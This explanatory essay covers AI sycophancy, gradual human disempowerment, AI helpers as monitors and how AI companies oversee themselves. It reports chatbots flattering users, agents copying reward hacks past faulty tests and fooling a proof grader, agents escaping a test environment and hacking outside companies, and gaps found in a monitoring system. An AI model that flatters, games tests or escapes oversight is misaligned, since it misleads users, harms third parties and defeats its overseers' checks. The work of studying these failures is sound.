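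Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether they concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but far below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. Ratings can therefore reflect mistakes that users have noticed, but users who still believe a falsehood will probably rate the conversation well.

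Users choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. Training chatbots on people's preferences also might not create the problem, though it can't be relied on to remove it. AI companies often train a "preference model" to predict which replies people will like, then use it to train the chatbot. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were.

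### Why people trust a machine that agrees with them

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed the actions users described about 50% more often than people did. The researchers then ran two experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the replies higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

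Steve Rathje and colleagues reported a similar result for politics the same year. After talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. They considered this chatbot unbiased and one that disagreed with them highly biased. This fits the bias blind spot, since people who think their own view is accurate will see no bias in a machine that shares it. An officer who asked an assistant whether she had been right to refuse a family would probably hear that she had, and trust the assistant more for saying so.

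In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later explained that it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but trials with users had gone well, and the company released it. Users then mocked the flattery in public, which shows that people can notice sycophancy when it is crude and sudden. These users could compare the update with the previous version, but the officer in the eighth year of her loop has no earlier version to compare with.

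### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in the institutions that depended on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for it as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
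2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without intending to, because these institutions need their work and cooperation.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the others.
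6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

No AI system has to disobey anyone or seek power for this to happen. Each could do exactly what its owner asked.

Firms serve people because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink and firms would have less reason to serve former workers. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose to competitors that didn't.

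Cultures have depended on people to pass them on. A belief can spread even if it harms the people who hold it, but a belief that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. Kulveit and colleagues think this limit would weaken once AI systems could create ideas and pass them on among themselves. Their argument also applies to voting, since people could keep the right to vote but use it to express opinions that AI systems had largely formed.

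States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens because it hardly taxes them. If an automated state shared out the profits of AI, people would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

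The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the evidence for it is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people built while the state needed their taxes can survive after it stops needing them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. But human officials still count those votes and human police still enforce the results, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that would need neither. Robodebt, however, shows that an agency can depend on its staff and still not listen to them.

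Sharma and colleagues see a link between this hypothesis and their own study. Before AI replaces people outright, they expect people to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, and the people in them have stopped expressing their own values, important work could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing it. (Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both papers, so one isn't independent support for the other.)

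### Would people notice and resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out how people would react and contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise, and their resistance can slow or redirect a technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it.

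Jedlička adds two reasons to doubt a smooth decline. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to take it back, a response called reactance. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI so differently that a single worldwide outcome seems unlikely. He coins the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect overwhelmingly powerful AI. A forecast of disempowerment could therefore prove false because people believed it and acted on it.

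This is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. The writers won because studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Success may depend heavily on whether people organise while employers and governments still need them.

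People also have to feel that they are losing something before they resist. Many Americans object to what they can see of AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% opposed a data centre in their community. But an electricity bill is easier to notice than a change in one's own standards, and the people who asked Claude to judge their partners weren't defending a freedom they felt it had taken.

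### Can AI helpers give the overseer back her distance?

People could also ask AI to warn them. An AI helper, which wouldn't be seeking promotion, could read all 10,000 of the officer's files and compare this year's refusals with those from eight years ago.

Experiments show that such help can work. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. But unlike the question of whether 10 days is too harsh, these questions had answers that the story settled, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

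A helper also has to be independent of what it checks. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI models used as judges favour models that make mistakes like their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. If the benefits agency bought its program and its helper from the same company, the helper might miss the program's mistakes because it tends to make the same ones.

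Helpers might also change one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The table gives results for one OpenAI model in several of the experiments.

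| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it worked alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, then the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents often said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Many agents copied the cheat even after a rejection, perhaps because it also gave them a method that worked. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

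The experiment with the AI reviewer is partly encouraging for the use of AI monitors. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a model can catch a cheat that copies of it would commit in another role. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the shared record cheated anyway, so rejecting the bad work did not stop the behaviour. Vaid recommends running hidden tests on work and getting warnings to the team before accepting it.

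These results don't show that monitors corrupt one another. Vaid never tested whether a reviewer that had seen accepted cheats would start to approve them, the equivalent of the officer's changing limit. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The effect also nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, so a monitor with no memory of earlier cases may be safer than one that remembers its team's accepted cheats. Results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but in another study Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

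Some AI agents object when others cheat. Davide Paglieri and colleagues (2026) were observing a group of agents working on mathematical proofs when one found a way to fool the automatic grader. According to the technology site tbreak, the trick helped the group get through its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents checked the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but nobody had given them the means to stop the cheating. Like Colleen Taylor in the Robodebt case, they had noticed the fault and judged it correctly. An agency that wants AI helpers to act as a check has to decide who must respond to their complaints.

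### Should people ever hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public over whether people should one day let a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, decide for them. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. She also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken in February of wanting to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

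Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for greater efficiency or security, Castro reported in Newsweek. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were quicker, and distinguished governing people from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

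The executives disagree less than headlines suggest. They all sell systems that take over more and more work, and they all say publicly that they want people to stay in charge. The belief that nobody has a choice may be more worrying. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share a "silent consensus" that AI will take over from humans. He said they believe this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) heard much the same from someone building AI at a large company. This belief can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect to lose control have little reason to build ways to keep it.

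The best argument for delegating decisions to AI starts with driving. If self-driving cars kill half as many people as human drivers do, a law that keeps people at the wheel leads to more deaths every year. Passengers don't need to understand how the car decides. Hospitals and police can count the deaths without the manufacturer's help, and a city that doesn't like the figures can withdraw the cars' permits. Delegation is reasonable when people can measure the result by their own standard and can take back the power to decide. Having a human check every decision might even do harm, because people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

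The case for a permanent human check is that people might be wrong about how good the AI is. Their evidence that it decides better than they do rests on their own judgement, which the AI may have changed. They can correct this mistake as long as they can take a decision back, but it could be permanent if they give up that power. The power is therefore worth keeping even if the AI is very probably better. This argument is strongest for decisions whose results can't simply be counted, such as how much help a poor family deserves. Amodei's point about legitimacy doesn't depend on people being wrong about the AI, because they may be entitled to govern themselves even if they do it badly.

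Both arguments allow people to delegate a great deal while they keep the power to set the aims, inspect the results and withdraw the permission. People must be able to use that power in practice as well as hold it legally. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues for reserving some important decisions for people, even where people are slower, because they lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. If none of the benefits agency's officers could still assess a claim without a score, switching off its program would leave thousands of families unpaid, so the managers would keep it on even if they had every right to stop using it.

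## How AI companies check themselves

The employees of the company that built an AI system are the first people who could take a decision back from it. They often see how a model behaves months before the public does. But, like the benefits officer, they depend on the organisation they would be checking, and they increasingly rely on its models to do their own work.

AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The programmer Simon Willison writes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding agent. Neither figure measures how carefully anyone read the code. A programmer who types one sentence of instructions and approves the result after a glance would presumably count as steering the change.

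### A letter that the bosses signed too

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown rather than start one.

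A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories judged the industry by its risks to society, a standard their employers don't control. But the letter was a weak check on any one company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, so a junior researcher at either company could sign without contradicting her bosses. The signatories were also asking a government to act, rather than their own managers.

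In September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. The letter may have encouraged them, but the hack may have too. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also change a particular decision. On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, by its own account because its researchers had concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the danger of unauthorised behaviour.

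Eleven days later OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

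Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The three also said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

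Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on secrets, even to an evaluator it invited, and an employee can break a rule while doing something useful. Outsiders can't tell how much of each account is true, because OpenAI hasn't explained in any detail what the researchers did.

The dismissals could weaken other checks, whichever side is right. An engineer who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't tell how much she may safely say to METR, so her safest choice is to say less. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about them had already discouraged open disagreement. Nobody outside OpenAI has measured whether its staff now speak up less, but the fear has some basis, because the study by Dyck and colleagues found that employees who exposed corporate fraud often lost their jobs.

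### Pauses, alarms and safety cases

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. For two weeks in the summer, it paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this pause to the Hugging Face hack and to early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access.

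These pauses had the clearest effect of any check at AI companies in 2026. Only a company's managers could stop the machines the same day, while researchers could give warnings and outsiders could publish.

OpenAI also made rules for stopping runs. Under procedures that Fortune (2026) described in August, automatic monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they must pause the run. By November a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If both the procedures and this system apply to a run, up to an hour can pass between the detection and the order, so a faster cutoff would save little time. It would help more to know how staff decide that an alarm is false, since frequent false alarms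 could cause something like approval fatigue.

The same document sets out three stages for a model, research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Campbell (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that OpenAI no longer allows its most advanced models live internet access during training.

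OpenAI also wants to base its decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate. A simple one might be that a model can't do damage outside its test environment because it has no route to the internet, supported by a list of the attempts to find one. The advantage is that a sceptical reader can attack each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

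A safety case needs a reader who can reject it. Oil companies in British waters must have a regulator accept theirs before they operate a platform. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case too, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and fourteen people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

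At OpenAI, the people who can reject a safety argument work for the company or sit on its board. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI wrote the framework and can rewrite it, much as NASA's engineers could revise how much damage to a seal was acceptable.

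In July OpenAI also broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and assigned biological risk and hacking to separate senior staff. No single team now sees all the risks together, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. This is a small case of what MacIntyre calls compartmentalisation. The new arrangement may still work, since specialists inside a team can notice things that a central office would miss, and OpenAI slowed its next model in August, after the old team had gone.

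### Visitors with access

OpenAI has let outsiders examine it from inside on at least two occasions. After the Hugging Face hack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on its premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the data they had seen were too limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the report. Readers usefully learn from this that the company had a say in what they would see, but they have to take METR's word for how much the redactions mattered.

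The other review tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work, from 21 July to 11 August, by one person from METR and one from Redwood. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI has since extended it to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models, and said that it fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

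Two visitors found flaws in three weeks that OpenAI's much larger staff had either missed or not yet fixed, which is strong evidence that outsiders with good access can detect flaws. They also brought their own idea of what a monitoring system should achieve. But they couldn't make OpenAI fix anything. METR hasn't evaluated the company's claim that it fixed the flaws, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

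The review also covered the system only as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was changing the system during the review, and parts of the reviewers' description were out of date when they published their findings ten weeks after finishing. To be a stable check, reviewers would have to return whenever the models or the monitoring changed substantially, and OpenAI currently decides whether they do.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators who stay

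In November Amodei proposed legislation that would make such visits permanent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the companies with the most advanced models to:

- assess the risks of their models;
- submit to outside testing and audits;
- accept evaluators who work inside the company;
- wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

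Under the proposals, none of which is law, the government could also block training it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development and lists steps that Anthropic has already taken voluntarily.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the evaluators would have "employee-like access". This could combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's freedom to report. A permanent evaluator could ask in March why a warning from January had disappeared from the file, whereas someone visiting for three weeks would see only what was available during the visit.

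The evaluators' freedom to report would depend on who chose, paid and could dismiss them. The table compares two existing arrangements with one that lawmakers could adopt.

| Checker | Who appoints them | Who pays them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Visiting reviewers, such as METR's | Their own organisation, if OpenAI agrees to the visit | Their own organisation | Their own organisation, though OpenAI can stop inviting them |
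| Permanent evaluators, if lawmakers copied the Gujarat audit experiment | A public body, at random | A common fund | The public body |

Even the last arrangement might not keep evaluators independent for long. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York paid its own examiners and stationed them inside large banks. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what it should learn from the financial crisis. He found that its staff had deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's engineers may also come to see its problems as the engineers do. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would help, but they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

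### Would the plan serve the public or Anthropic?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing established companies of asking for rules that suit them and hold back their rivals. Amodei expected this, having written in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that people accuse Anthropic of it whenever the company supports regulation.

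Karpf (2026) raises a related doubt about the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He therefore asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Strict rules could well protect the leading companies. OpenAI's extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A newcomer would find that extra computing harder to afford. The waiting period might also help the leader. If Anthropic is two months ahead of a competitor and each has to wait 75 days, Anthropic is still two months ahead afterwards.

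But this is also the best argument for the waiting period. The employees who signed the July letter wrote that no company dares to slow down alone, and a rule that binds everyone lets each company be careful without falling behind. Such a rule can be good for both Anthropic and the public. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports public testing before release and independent assessments, so Anthropic isn't alone in wanting outside checks, though such rules might protect OpenAI too.

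The plan's details matter more than who proposed it. If the companies drafted the tests and picked the evaluators, Sacks would have a strong case. If a public body did both, and the government could stop Anthropic's training because of a bad report, Anthropic would be giving up some of its power. Amodei had to answer similar suspicions about power that month in the dispute over delegating decisions to AI, and a law would protect people better than anything he says about his intentions.

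### What only the companies know

Most of the public evidence about these checks comes from the companies themselves, or from outsiders whose access the companies controlled. Even a company's own statements can be hard to reconcile. In October Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Nobody outside Google can tell whether something changed in between or the two statements measure different things.

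Companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI's failures make up most of the record for 2026, partly because it disclosed them and gave METR access. According to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models reached real organisations during tests. Suppose one company has 10 incidents in a year and detects 8, while another has 30 and detects 5. If both publish everything they detect, the first will look worse, although it has fewer incidents and detects a much larger share of them.

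OpenAI hasn't said how often its leaders have rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or how many alarms its staff have cleared as false. It could publish both numbers without revealing how its monitoring works. An outside reviewer could then re-examine a random sample of the cleared alarms to find out how many were real.
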